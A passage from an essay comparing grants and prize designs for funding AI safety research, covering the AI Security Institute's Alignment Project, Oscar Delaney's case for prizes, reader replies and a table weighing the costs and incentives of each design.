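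Britain's AI Security Institute gave 27 million pounds to 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project. The average grant, 450,000 pounds, was roughly twice the total paid by all the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge. The round reportedly received over 800 applications, which would mean that fewer than one in 13 succeeded.

If each of the 800 applications took three weeks, together they took about 50 years of work. At 100,000 pounds per researcher per year, the grants would buy about 270 years of research, so the applications would have taken about a fifth as much work as the grants paid for. In Gross and Bergstrom's illustration, proposals used up more than three-quarters of the value of the research even when 15 per cent of applicants won. Each application to this programme would have had to take about 12 weeks to reach that share. Large academic teams may spend that long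 on a proposal, but nobody has measured how long these applicants spent.

### The case for more prizes

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, argued that donors should use prizes more. He thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution, and publicity adds to the reward. Two of his arguments are specific to AI. Paying later could be cheaper for donors whose investments are growing quickly, and AI systems may by then be able to do much of the judging.

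The investment argument is the weaker one, because the donor gains only if contestants are more patient than the donor, and a small team living on its savings is usually less patient. Suppose 100,000 dollars due in two years costs a donor only 50,000 dollars today. Contestants who can earn the same return will also value it at 50,000 dollars today, and in the raffle they would do half as much work as for the same sum paid now. The judging argument is stronger, since expert time is scarce and the prizes for eliciting latent knowledge used a lot of it.

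Delaney also warns that contestants will exploit a badly specified target, and that a judging panel is expensive and leads contestants to guess what the judges like. He adds that prizes can pull people away from more important work and discourage teams from sharing early results, and that innovators may be too poor or too cautious to compete. He suggests some funding in advance and interim prizes in exchange for publishing.

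He thinks the most promising candidate for a prize is hardware that would let outsiders verify how a data centre uses its chips, because a sponsor can describe in detail what it needs. For example, a sponsor could promise to buy a set number of working devices. He also sees scope for prizes in AI control, which means supervising a model that may not be trustworthy, and in parts of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He doubts anybody can specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize, and he thinks policy research is poorly suited to prizes.

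One reader, Austin, replied that advocates put too much weight on the size of the purse and too little on finding contestants, lowering their costs and giving fast feedback. He thought that the modestly paid book-review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had found good writers, while Open Philanthropy's well-paid essay prizes had disappointed. He also suggested an annual award whose main reward would be prestige. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help establish that prestige. These are impressions, but they fit the evidence from the Royal Agricultural Society, whose gold medals attracted more entrants than larger cash prizes did.

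### How the designs compare

| Design | Cost of entering | Duplicated work | Gap between reward and aim | Secrecy | Credibility | Added research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged essays and proposals | Days or weeks | Likely, since entrants work apart | Entrants may write to please the judges | Little need for it after judging | Depends on the judges and on the sponsor's finances | Probably most among newcomers |
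| Calls for datasets | Weeks or months | Low, since the sponsor can use several good entries | Findings may not hold for newer models | Published tests can end up in training data | Organisers may withhold the top prizes | Doubtful if the dataset would have made a paper anyway |
| Searches for failures | Hours upwards | Grows with the field | Easy failures may crowd out important ones | Dangerous findings need private rounds | Good, since sponsors need searchers again | Likely, but companies may keep it private |
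| White-Box Challenge | Weeks, with much help from language models | Several known cases | Sampling did best in Phase 1 | Leaders had reason to keep quiet | The best score must win, but results were delayed | New methods; their value is not yet clear |
| Retroactive prizes | None | Little effect | Follows one manager's judgement | Encourages publication | Rests on the fund's word | Only if researchers expect the award |
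| Grants | Weeks for a proposal | The funder can limit overlap | Payment does not depend on results | The funder can set conditions | Money comes first | Likely for people who need a salary |

A scored prize suits a problem if the sponsor can generate tests that contestants have never seen and a higher score reliably reflects more progress toward the sponsor's goal. Estimating a random network's output meets the first condition, and verification hardware may meet both. The estimation contest would be harder to run with trained networks, because contestants could use unlimited computing beforehand to fit a predictor to that kind of network.

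Judged prizes suit early work on a vague problem, where the sponsor wants many people to spend a few days on it and is able to read their entries. They also suit failures that a judge can reproduce but no program can rank by importance. Grants are better suited to months of theoretical work that will probably fail, or to research that has to stay confidential. The sponsors described here have mostly followed this pattern. The Inverse Scaling Prize is a partial exception because it combined a measurable property with a panel's opinion of each finding's importance.

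There is very little evidence on what these programmes added. Counts of entries and winners don't show what people would have done without the prize, and sponsors have published little on whether anyone later used the winning ideas or whether newcomers stayed in the field. A sponsor could learn more by listing twelve comparable problems, offering prizes for a random half, and following the work on all of them for a few years. The agricultural society's fixed rotation of prizes accidentally gave historians a similar comparison.
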